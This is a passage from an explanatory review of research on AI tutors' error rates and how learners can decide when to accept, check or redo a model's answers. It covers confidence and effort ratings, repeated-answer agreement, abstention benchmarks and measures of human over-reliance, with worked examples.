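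The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy most on problems the models rated as easy, by 18 percentage points, compared with 6 points in the hardest-rated group. Part of this difference arises because the model never solved the original problem in 42% of the hardest-rated pairs, so the passage could not make it do worse. When Akimitsu excluded the pairs that models rarely solved, the pattern became weaker and was no longer statistically significant.

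The overall 12-point drop is much better established. It matters for tutoring because students often paste in more of a worksheet than the question needs. The models' written work showed little sign of the drop. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the reasoning shown in 86% of responses to the original problems and 85% of responses to those with the passage.

Models are also poor judges of what students find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of questions from medical, English-language and US college admission exams. The ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the difficulty real students experienced, and they predicted the models' own errors little better than chance. This is a harsh test of self-knowledge, because the models were rating difficulty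 for students and could see the correct answers. Still, it suggests that a student should not rely more on an answer because the tutor called the problem easy.

After a model answers, questions about things other than its confidence can better indicate whether it is right. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models answered questions from 38 tasks in eight domains, including maths, science and coding. After each answer, the model rated its confidence and six other things, such as the effort the task had taken and its ability to do it. Effort or ability ratings usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model raised the AUC, a measure of this separation, by 0.07 to 0.10 on average compared with confidence alone. Effort worked best on tasks that required reasoning, while confidence and ability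 worked better on factual recall. Confidence was too high almost everywhere, and effort ratings gave a more realistic estimate of success.

A student with a statistics question might therefore learn more by asking how much effort an answer took than by asking how confident the tutor is. But the advantage may be smaller than it looks, because picking the best scale for each model after seeing the results makes that scale look better than it is. A better question about confidence can also close the gap. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 mini for its four best guesses with a confidence for each, on a subset of the tasks, confidence reached an AUC of 0.89, the same as ability.

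These results look much better than Akimitsu's, perhaps partly because of the range of tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues pooled questions from very different tasks, so ratings could score well just by being less favorable for the kinds of task that models usually fail. Akimitsu's problems all came from one field at one level, which is closer to the situation of a student who asks a tutor dozens of questions for the same course and wants to know which answers to doubt. The timing also differed, since Akimitsu's models rated the problems without trying to solve them.

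### Agreement between repeated answers

A student can also ask the same question several times in fresh chats and see whether the answers match. This takes time and works best when answers are short enough to compare.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested the idea on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model worked as an agent, searching for documents and reading them before it answered, and attempted each of 200 questions ten times. The questions required combining facts from more than one document.

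For three of the models, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88%, from between 74% and 82% for a single run, but the runs agreed on only 54% to 62% of the questions. For Gemini, the method raised accuracy only from 72% to 73%. Taking a majority vote among three runs gained at most 2 points for any model, because an agent that begins with a bad search tends to reach the same wrong answer each time. Agreement still predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.74 compared with 0.48 to 0.55 on the three models for which Mehta compared them.

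The signal was much less dependable on hard questions, which Mehta defined as those the four models answered correctly less than 40% of the time on average. For this analysis, a model counted as consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of searches and other actions. Under the main scoring rule, which required one answer to contain the other, three of the four models were slightly less accurate on hard questions when they were consistent than when they were inconsistent.

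That reversal depends on the scoring. The stricter rule rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Under a more lenient rule based on shared words, consistency was associated with higher accuracy for all four models, by 9 to 16 points. These comparisons are shaky because each group had only 9 to 24 questions.

The remaining error rate matters more to a student than the choice of rule. In 61 cases, a model was consistent on a hard question, meaning it took much the same path every time. The main rule marked the majority answer wrong in 52 of these cases, but Mehta attributes about 30% of those to wording. That leaves about 36 real errors, so the models were still wrong more often than right in these cases.

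*The Hot Mess of AI* seems to suggest the opposite. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) drew at least 30 answers to each question and divided the models' error into bias, which repeats, as when a model picks the same wrong option every time, and variance, which comes from scatter among the answers. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer. Even among answers to the same question, longer attempts scattered more than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate. In one family of models, Qwen3, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

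Repeating a question should therefore expose errors best on long, hard problems, which is where Mehta found agreement least trustworthy. These findings are compatible because the models were less consistent on hard questions (42% of cases) than on easy ones (70%), but got so many hard questions wrong that even their consistent answers were mostly errors. Disagreement can therefore warn a student that an answer may be wrong, but agreement on a hard question is not good evidence that it is right.

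On easy questions, the danger is that a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Akimitsu's models attempted every version of every problem five times, and the irrelevant passage made their answers less accurate but almost equally stable. Among models with no reasoning mode, the passage made answers slightly more stable, which means these models repeated the same wrong answer more often. All the models ran at a setting that suppresses random variation, so a student using an ordinary chatbot might see more disagreement between answers.

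### Declining to answer

If a tutor declined every question it would otherwise get wrong, a learner would hardly need an estimate of its error rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures, among other things, how close models come to this. The benchmark originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. A model may decline any question. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. This rate fell from 92% to 51% between the two OpenAI models.

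According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, answering 79% of the questions correctly at its highest effort setting. Its net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, is 67. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, would then be about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate, 4%. The very small LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, which shows that a model can know little and still rarely guess.

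A low hallucination rate is therefore not the same as a low error rate. Let p be the share of a task class that the model can answer correctly, and g the share of the remaining questions on which it guesses wrongly instead of declining. Out of all questions, it answers p correctly and (1 − p)g wrongly. The chance that an answer it gives is wrong is

(1 − p)g / (p + (1 − p)g)

The table compares a model with g = 0.59, close to the rate implied for Fable, with one that has g = 0.04.

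| Share it can answer (p) | Share of the rest it guesses (g) | Questions declined | Given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 4% | 6% |
| 90% | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 59% | 20.5% | 37% |
| 50% | 4% | 48% | 4% |

A student using the model that guesses often still has to know p, because the chance of a wrong answer rises from 6% in the easier class to 37% in the harder one. The cautious model's error rate depends much less on p, but that model leaves almost half of the questions in the harder class unanswered.

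Refusals are also evidence about a model's other answers. At g = 0.59, a model makes about three wrong guesses for every two questions it declines, so if it declines 10% of a student's chart questions, it is probably answering another 14% wrongly. At g = 0.04, it makes only about one wrong guess for every 24 refusals. When a model guesses often, refusals are a sign that its answers to that whole class of question are risky, though a student may take occasional refusals as evidence that the tutor knows its limits.

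All of this assumes that g is about the same on the student's task as on the benchmark, and it may not be. AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts. A model may detect gaps in its recall of dates but fail to detect when it has misread a chart or misdiagnosed a mistake in a student's working.

Results on other hard tasks give some reason for doubt. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let six models decline questions from difficult benchmarks in maths, science and other fields. Gemini 3 Flash declined so few that its accuracy on the questions it answered was 52.5%, compared with 52.4% when it had to answer them all. Some models improved much more when instructed to reflect first on their confidence, effort and ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 28% when forced to answer to 42%, and DeepSeek V3.2 from 38% to 53%. But no model did better than 53% under any instruction, so even in the best case nearly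 half of the answers given were wrong. These models are older than the ones at the top of AA-Omniscience, so newer ones may do better on such tasks too.

### Predictors trained on past errors

The remaining option is to train a separate program to forecast errors. It learns which features tend to accompany wrong answers from a set already marked right or wrong, then estimates the risk that each new answer is wrong.

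Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained predictors of this kind on the seven ratings that models gave after answering. Their best method, gradient boosting, combines many small decision trees. Compared with a predictor that used confidence alone, it raised the AUC for three proprietary models by 0.05 on standard tasks and 0.11 on hard ones. For nine open models, the gains were 0.11 and 0.17. Averaging the ratings worked less well than using confidence alone, so the gains depended on learning how much weight to give each rating.

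Adding more signals doesn't always improve prediction. Mehta trained a predictor on both agreement and stated confidence for 100 questions, and it did no better than agreement alone, though 100 questions may be too few for a predictor to learn a modest relationship. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the models' ratings predicted errors less well in multi-step reasoning than in factual recall, which is a problem for a tutor in maths or statistics.

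A university or the tutor's maker could build such a predictor, but a single learner can't, because it requires a large set of marked answers from the same kind of task and preferably from the same model. They could start with the exam feedback that Herklotz and colleagues checked by hand. But little of that feedback contained errors, and all of it came from GPT-4, so the predictor might learn patterns that don't hold for a newer tutor. Each time the model changed, someone would have to mark at least a sample of new answers to see whether the predictor still worked.

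Even a good warning has to be read alongside the error rate for that type of task. For example, a tutor might be wrong on 2% of a student's algebra questions and 38% of the chart questions, with a predictor that flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. This predictor has an AUC of 0.70, about the middle of the range that Mehta found for agreement. Among the algebra answers, 6% of the flagged ones and 1% of the unflagged ones are wrong. Among the chart answers, the figures are 65% and 23%. An unflagged chart answer is therefore about four times as likely to be wrong as a flagged algebra answer.

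## How much should a learner rely on an answer, given the error rate?

A 10% chance of error may be fine in an answer that a student will use once and forget, but far too high in one that goes onto a revision sheet. What to do about an error rate depends on how serious a mistake would be, how much effort a check would take and how reliable it would be, how well the student would do alone, and what the student would learn by doing the work. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) groups the influences on reliance in much the same way: how often people believe the model is right, how often they believe they are right themselves, and what is at stake.

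### Accept, check or work alone

Let e be the tutor's error rate in a task class and h the learner's own error rate on the same tasks. A wrong final answer costs L. A check costs c and catches a share d of wrong answers, its detection rate. Working alone costs w in time and effort, and a learner who doesn't do the work loses learning worth K. If all the costs are in the same unit, such as minutes of study, the expected costs are:

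- accept the answer: eL + K
- check it, then accept it if it passes: c + e(1 − d)L + K
- work alone: w + hL

This assumes that a check never flags a right answer and that the learner can fix any error it catches at no further cost. Checking then beats accepting when the loss it prevents, edL, is greater than c, which means when

e > c/(dL)

Suppose accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to check an answer, so L = 10 and c = 1. A learner who catches 90% of wrong answers by checking should check whenever the tutor's error rate is above 11%. A learner who catches 15%, about the rate at which learners in one experiment reported a chatbot's errors, should check only when the error rate is above 67%, and few tutors are wrong that often. At an error rate of 40%, this learner loses an average of 4 per answer by accepting everything (leaving out K) and 4.4 by rereading each answer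 first.

Rereading catches few errors because it relies on the same knowledge that failed to reveal the error the first time. Reading more slowly raises c, the effort of checking, but does little to raise d, the share of errors caught. An outside check, such as running the code, finding a worked example in the textbook or asking a teacher, depends less on what the learner already knows. If it takes three times as much effort as rereading but catches 90% of errors, it is worth doing when the error rate is above 33%. At an error rate of 40%, it reduces the expected loss, including the effort of checking, to 3.4.

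*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for software agents that pass work along a chain. A stronger check is worth using if the value of the extra resources it uses is less than the product of the loss from an error, the probability of an error, and the added detection rate. The model also includes failures that an agent introduces itself, which checking its input cannot prevent. Similarly, a student who miscopies or misapplies one in five right answers gets only 80% of the benefit of checking, so the 11% threshold rises to 14%.

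The threshold also rises if the learner can't always correct the errors they catch. A student who discovers that an answer is wrong may have to solve the problem alone, and will then get it wrong with probability h. Each caught error then saves L(1 − h) instead of L, so for a student with h = 35% the threshold rises from 11% to 17%, before counting the extra time.

False alarms matter most where errors are rare, because nearly all flagged answers are then correct. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify citations, checking with a language model cost about a hundred times as much as checking with simple rule-based software. It was worth the extra cost mainly where bad citations were common, or where a person reviewed the flagged ones afterwards.

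A check is also worthless if its result would not change what the learner does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for software agents that can act on a stored memory, verify it first or abstain. Verification can help only when the stakes are between two limits. Below the lower limit, the agent should act even if the check fails, and above the upper limit, it should abstain even if the check succeeds.

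The same thing happens to a student with e = 40%, h = 35% and L = 10, if w and K are small enough to ignore. Working alone has an expected loss of 3.5. With d = 0.15, an answer that passes the rereading still has a 36% chance of being wrong, so accepting it has an expected loss of 3.6. The student should work alone whether or not the answer passes, and can skip the rereading.

A learner who has a signal about a single answer, such as agreement between repeated answers, can use a finer rule than one who knows only the error rate for that class of task. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study systems that have a fallible score for each answer and can also run a check that takes more resources but settles whether the answer is right. If the score equals the true probability that the answer is right, the best policy is to accept answers that score above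 an upper threshold, reject those below a lower one, and run the check on those in between.

For example, suppose the penalty is 10 for accepting a wrong answer, 1 for a full check and 4 for rejecting a right answer. Accepting has the lowest expected penalty when the probability of being right is above 90%, and rejecting has the lowest when it is below 25%. If every answer scores 60%, the learner has to check them all, for an average penalty of 1. If half the answers score 98% and half score 22%, the average score is still 60%, but the learner can accept the first half and reject the rest, for an average penalty of 0.54. Both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated, but the second saves work because it separates answers that are likely right from those that are likely wrong. Kiyani and colleagues assign no penalty to rejecting a wrong answer. That suits software that can generate another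 answer better than it suits a student who then has to do the problem.

### An example with three kinds of problem

The learner's own error rate matters as much as the tutor's. For example, a maths course might have equal numbers of routine calculations, word problems and diagram problems. The tutor is wrong on 2% of the calculations, 10% of the word problems and 40% of the diagram problems, and the student working alone is wrong on 10%, 25% and 35%. The table shows the percentage of final answers that are wrong under five policies.

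| Policy | Calculations | Word problems | Diagrams | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 2 | 10 | 40 | 17.3 |
| Never accept | 10 | 25 | 35 | 23.3 |
| Choose the better source for each kind | 2 | 10 | 35 | 15.7 |
| Accept unless suspicious | 2.1 | 8.5 | 29.1 | 13.2 |
| Spot every wrong answer | 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 | 5.6 |

Deciding by class whether to accept the tutor's answers beats accepting them all by only 1.7 percentage points, and the whole gain comes from the diagrams. This student can gain no more than that from knowing the error rates alone.

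Telling right answers from wrong ones within a class of problems can help much more. The "suspicious" student in the fourth row doubts half of the tutor's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and replaces every doubted answer with their own. This modest ability lowers the average error rate to 13.2%. It helps most with diagrams and slightly hurts with calculations, where most of the doubted answers were right. A student who spotted every wrong answer would err only on the 5.6% of problems that both the tutor and the student get wrong.

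The last two rows assume that the student's errors are independent of the tutor's. If the two tend to fail on the same problems, the gain shrinks, because the student replaces one wrong answer with another. If their errors overlap as much as possible, even a student who spots every wrong answer does no better than one who chooses by class.

Calibrated trust doesn't mean accepting answers at the rate at which they are right. A student who knows that 90% of the word-problem answers are right might accept 90% of them, picked at random, and work alone on the rest. The student would then get 11.5% wrong, compared with 10% by accepting them all. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove the general point for yes/no decisions. If an AI is right 70% of the time, someone who can't tell its right advice from its wrong advice and follows 70% of it can expect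 to be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for following all of it. A person who follows 70% of the advice can be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, depending on which 70% they follow.

The table counts only today's mistakes. By that standard, the student should accept every calculation and word-problem answer and would never practise either. The terms for learning and effort can reverse this. Working alone beats accepting when

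K − w > (h − e)L

With L = 10, the right-hand side is 0.8 for calculations, 1.5 for word problems and −0.5 for diagrams. If the learning is worth 1 more than the effort it takes, the student should work alone on calculations and diagrams and accept the tutor's answers to word problems. If it is worth 2 more, the student should work alone on everything. In ungraded practice that a teacher will go over anyway, L may be closer to 2 than to 10. The tutor's advantage on word problems is then worth 0.3, so a small benefit from practice outweighs it. Accepting the tutor's answers looks better before a deadline, because L is higher when marks are at stake and w is higher when time is short. K is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, since the loss appears only later, when the student has to work without help.

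### Relying too much and relying on the wrong answers

A student can lose marks by following the tutor too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong problems. Both show up as wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, but they call for different remedies. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two. They define a person's reliance level as

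Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H]

where y^H is the person's own answer, y^AI is the AI's answer and a is the final one. In words, it is the probability of going with the AI when the two disagree. Cases of agreement don't count, because there the final answer can't show whom the person followed.

Guo and colleagues then compare four scores:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI and always following one's own answer.
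- The benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers case by case, using all the information available.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could reach if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person did.
- B is the real person's score.

The gap between R and R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources. The person's shortfall from R, as a share of that gap, splits into two parts:

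- reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀)
- discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀)

If errors are independent, then on 100 of the diagram problems the student and the tutor are both right on 39, only the tutor is right on 21, only the student is right on 26, and neither is right on 14. If they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, they disagree on 47 problems. The baseline is the 65 right answers the student gets by always working alone. If a perfect reader of the available clues could settle every disagreement correctly, the benchmark is 86, a possible gain of 21 right answers.

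This student sides with the tutor in 23 of the 47 disagreements, and the tutor is right in 13 of those. The student scores 68, while an ideal decision-maker who also sided with the tutor 23 times would score 84. Of the possible gain of 21 problems, trusting the tutor a little less could recover at most 2 (a reliance loss of 10%), and better discrimination could recover 16 (a discrimination loss of 76%). The student has already achieved the remaining 14%.

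Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analyzed real data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People in the experiment answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the advice didn't improve their scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. The re-analysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the shortfall in their scores came from following it on the wrong questions.

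The size of a discrimination loss depends on how much an ideal decision-maker could know. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that each question's features revealed who was right, which sets the benchmark as high as possible and exaggerates the loss. They also computed a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions held.

The framework can also show that people in an experiment had little to gain from knowing when to overrule the AI. In a study where people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was so much better than the people that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. The routine calculations in the three-class example are similar, since the tutor gets only 2% of them wrong.

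Guo and colleagues also draw on Fok and Weld's distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. A student who accepts a wrong calculation from a tutor with a 2% error rate has over-relied when judged by outcome, even though accepting it was a sound strategy. Over-reliance and under-reliance, measured as shares of answers, are outcome measures, so even a student who always makes the best available choice will usually score above zero on both.

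Two features of the framework fit tutoring poorly. It requires learners to have an answer of their own, which they often don't, and it counts copying a right answer as a success unless researchers include the value of learning in the payoff.

### Simpler measures and what they miss

Most experiments use simpler measures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report over-reliance and 8 report under-reliance. Eight report the agreement fraction, which is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and eight report the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. The student with the 100 diagram problems has an agreement fraction of 76% and a switch fraction of 49%. Neither figure depends on whether the tutor was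 right. In 53 of the 76 matches, the student would have given the same answer without the tutor.

Acceptance-based measures also count agreement as reliance. The student accepts 24 of the tutor's 40 wrong answers, which gives an over-reliance rate of 60%. But the student had already made the same mistake in 14 of those cases, and gave up a right answer for the tutor's wrong one in only 10.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before and after the advice, and drop all the cases where the first answer agrees with it. They use two measures:

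- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The student scores 13/21 on relative AI reliance and 16/26 on relative self-reliance, both 62%. About half of the reviewed studies use these measures, but neither measure includes cases where the tutor confirms a mistake the student has already made. These cases matter for tutoring because they may make the student surer of a misconception.

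The two measures also need to be read together. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right, will score about 30% on relative AI reliance and 70% on relative self-reliance. The 70% reflects a general reluctance to switch rather than skill at resisting bad advice. If the two scores add up to about 100%, the person is switching as readily to wrong advice as to right advice.

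By this test, people in some published studies barely distinguished right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Some saw only the AI's advice, while others also saw the words that influenced it highlighted. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports the same measures for an art task with non-experts and a dermatology task with professionals. The table gives both sets of results as switching rates.

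| Task | Switched to right advice (RAIR) | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice (100% − RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, advice only | 30% | 28% |
| Hotel reviews, with highlighted words | 39% | 31% |
| Art | 31% | 33% |
| Dermatology | 10% | 15% |

People in Schemmer and colleagues' advice-only group switched to right and wrong advice at nearly equal rates. This suggests that they could not identify wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues read the group's high self-reliance as a sign that they could. Highlighting appears to have helped a little, since it raised switching to right advice by 9 points and switching to wrong advice by a statistically insignificant 2. In dermatology, self-reliance was 85%, but the professionals hardly ever followed right advice either. In the art data, people who did better when the AI misled them tended to do worse when it was right (rank correlation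 −0.42).

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the relative measures to advice from language models and combines them into a ratio, the rate of switching to right advice divided by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means the person doesn't distinguish right advice from wrong. The ratio can mislead when both rates are low. Someone who follows 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice gets a ratio of 2, while someone who follows 90% and 50% gets 1.8, although the first person gains almost nothing from the AI.

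Researchers can measure reliance on numerical answers with the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and the person's first answer. If a student first estimates that a bar on a chart stands at 40, hears 60 from the tutor and settles on 55, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. This measure captures partial reliance, which a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice does not. But the weight is the same whether the bar actually stands at 60 or 40, so it can't show by itself whether the tutor's influence was good.

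### Why planted errors distort the results

The share of all answers that a learner handles appropriately has a further weakness, because it depends on how many wrong answers the experimenter includes. If H is the share of right answers that the learner accepts, and F the share of wrong answers accepted, then the share handled appropriately is

(1 − e)H + e(1 − F)

Suppose a trusting student accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while a suspicious student accepts 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, the trusting student correctly accepts or rejects 85% of them and the suspicious student 62%. If the experimenter makes half of the answers wrong, the figures become 65% and 70%, although neither student has changed behaviour. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem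 in job tests that allow AI, where pasting in the AI's reply can earn a good score that measures only the AI.

Experimenters have good reason to add errors, because a participant would have to work through about 500 answers to see 10 wrong ones from a tutor with a 2% error rate. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was right on 86% of reviews, but chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of those participants saw. People in the advice-only group were right 54% of the time after seeing the advice, better than the 50% they would have scored by always following it.

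With the AI's ordinary accuracy, that comparison reverses. Suppose people started with the same accuracy (55.5%) on the reviews the AI got right and those it got wrong, and switched at the rates in the table. If half of the advice were wrong, they would be right about 54% of the time, close to what Schemmer and colleagues observed, compared with 50% for always following it. If 14% of the advice were wrong, they would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 86% for always following it. The 65% isn't a forecast, because people might well switch more often once they saw how good the AI was. But the same behaviour can be slightly better than blind acceptance or far worse, depending on how much of the advice is wrong.

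Reporting H and F separately avoids the problem, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends doing so. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats H as the hit rate and F as the false-alarm rate in signal detection theory, a standard model of how people distinguish a signal from noise. In this model, discrimination is called sensitivity and is measured separately from bias, the general readiness to accept answers. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is 1.03 for the trusting student and 1.09 for the suspicious one, so they are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones and differ mainly in bias.

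Peh and colleagues use the same theory to score how well people check AI work. They treat over-reliance as a standard for accepting that work that is too lenient for the stakes. They warn against scoring people only on the errors they catch, because that rewards people who suspect everything.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on acceptance was not measurably different for right and wrong advice. According to the paper, the gain should not be taken as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Accepting more advice overall would also raise the share whenever the advice is right more often than wrong.

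Even H and F may differ between an experiment and ordinary use. People who see errors in half the answers have reason to become more suspicious than they would be with a real tutor. Reporting H and F separately removes the arithmetic distortion but doesn't correct for this added suspicion.

### Deciding with rough estimates

No student knows e, h, d, c, L and K precisely, and calculating the expected loss for each answer could take longer than checking it. But several of the conclusions hold for a wide range of values.

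Misjudging the error rate does little harm when the true rate is near the threshold, because checking an answer reduces the expected loss by edL − c, which is close to zero there. With L = 10, c = 1 and d = 0.9, checking saves 0.35 per answer at an error rate of 15% and 2.6 at 40%. A student who wrongly skips checking loses much more at the 40% rate, but one who can spot errors will notice that rate within a few answers.

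A student choosing between the tutor's answers and their own doesn't need to know which source is more accurate when the error rates are close. If the tutor is wrong on 40% of diagram problems and the student on 35%, the student would need about 1,500 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No student will collect that many, but choosing the worse source adds only 5 errors per 100 problems.

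Quick, decisive checks are almost always worth doing. If substituting a solution into an equation takes 0.1 units of effort and catches 90% of errors, it is worthwhile at any error rate above about 1%. Showing that a tutor's error rate is lower than that would take about 300 error-free answers, so the student may as well keep checking. The more laborious check is worthwhile only above an error rate of 11%, and a student could stop after it finds no error in 29 answers in a row, at 95% confidence and allowing for the 10% of errors it misses. A student willing to go by the most likely error rate, instead of a cautious upper bound, could stop sooner.

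Rereading an answer in an unfamiliar subject is a poor use of time even if the estimates are far off. If rereading caught 30% of errors instead of the assumed 15%, the threshold would still be 33%.

Kiyani and colleagues show that a system can decide well which answers to accept without knowing the error rate. Their algorithm starts with provisional thresholds for accepting and rejecting answers, and adjusts them each time a full check shows whether an answer was right. It also fully checks a small random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject, because it would never discover its mistakes among them otherwise. On maths problems and puzzles, this came close to the reliability of checking everything, with many fewer full checks. Students can likewise check an occasional answer, picked at random, that they feel sure about. They need a check that is nearly always right, such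 as an answer key or a teacher, because the algorithm treats the result of the full check as correct.

The estimate most likely to harm students is their estimate of their own detection rate, d. At an error rate of 40%, a student who believes d is 0.9 when it is really 0.15 expects an average loss of 1.4 per answer but incurs 4.4. Experience doesn't correct the belief, because an error the student misses looks just like a right answer. Students can estimate d by checking a set of answers that someone else has already marked, including some wrong ones, and counting how many of the wrong ones they miss.

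## Where do people expect an AI to fail?

Before students try a tutor on a new kind of question, they have some idea of how well it will do, based partly on what they have heard about it and partly on the answers they have seen it give. People tend to generalize from those answers as they would from a person's, assuming that a tutor that can do calculus can also add. These expectations influence which questions students bring to the tutor and which answers they check. The expectations can be badly wrong when a model's errors don't match what people find difficult.

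### Generalising from one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe this process with what they call the human generalization function:

b(x | x′, f)

A person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly is a number from 0 to 1. Before the person sees the model's answer to another question, x′, this belief is b(x | f). If the belief is the same after they see that answer, they have learned nothing from it about how f will do on x.

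To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name the model, so participants couldn't rely on its reputation. It collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles.

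For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations for the other. To find pairs where it did, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the early responses and used it to choose later pairs. BERT predicted which pairs would change people's beliefs with an AUC of 0.81, so people generalise in fairly consistent ways. For random pairs, it predicted that a wrong answer changes beliefs 46% of the time and a right one 32%. In one example, a correct answer to a basic colour question barely affects expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to change them.

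Students are often right not to generalise from one kind of task to another. Seeing the tutor solve an equation gives a student little reason to trust it more with reading charts. But this leaves students with only their prior beliefs to go on for many new kinds of question.

### How a better model can serve its user worse

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, whereas users choose what to ask, and their choices depend on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance in use as

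Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Their example has two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. But suppose a student has ten questions of each kind. The student sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, asks it those ten questions and gets ten right answers. The student sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all the maths, asks it all 30 questions and gets ten wrong answers. The second model gives ten more right answers, but its error rate in use is 33% instead of zero. If accepting a wrong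 answer does more harm than a right one does good, the student is better off with the weaker model.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one is at least as good on every question, provided that neither is always right or always wrong. The proof shows only that some pattern of use would produce a reversal, not that people use models that way.

To see whether it happens in practice, they compared the beliefs BERT predicted people would have with the actual answers of eight models. Their score rises with belief in right answers and falls with belief in wrong ones. They varied the weight on wrong answers to represent users who would rely on a model only if at least 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% sure it was right. The table shows three of the models, all now superseded.

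| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at 50% and lowest at 99%, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

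The evidence for that ranking is weak. GPT-4 still led at 90% and trailed by only 0.013 at 99%, on a sample of 500 question pairs with beliefs estimated by BERT. The low scores for all models in the last column are a more reliable result. At that setting, the score is close to people's average doubt about the wrong answers, so a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means they gave those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them.

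### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

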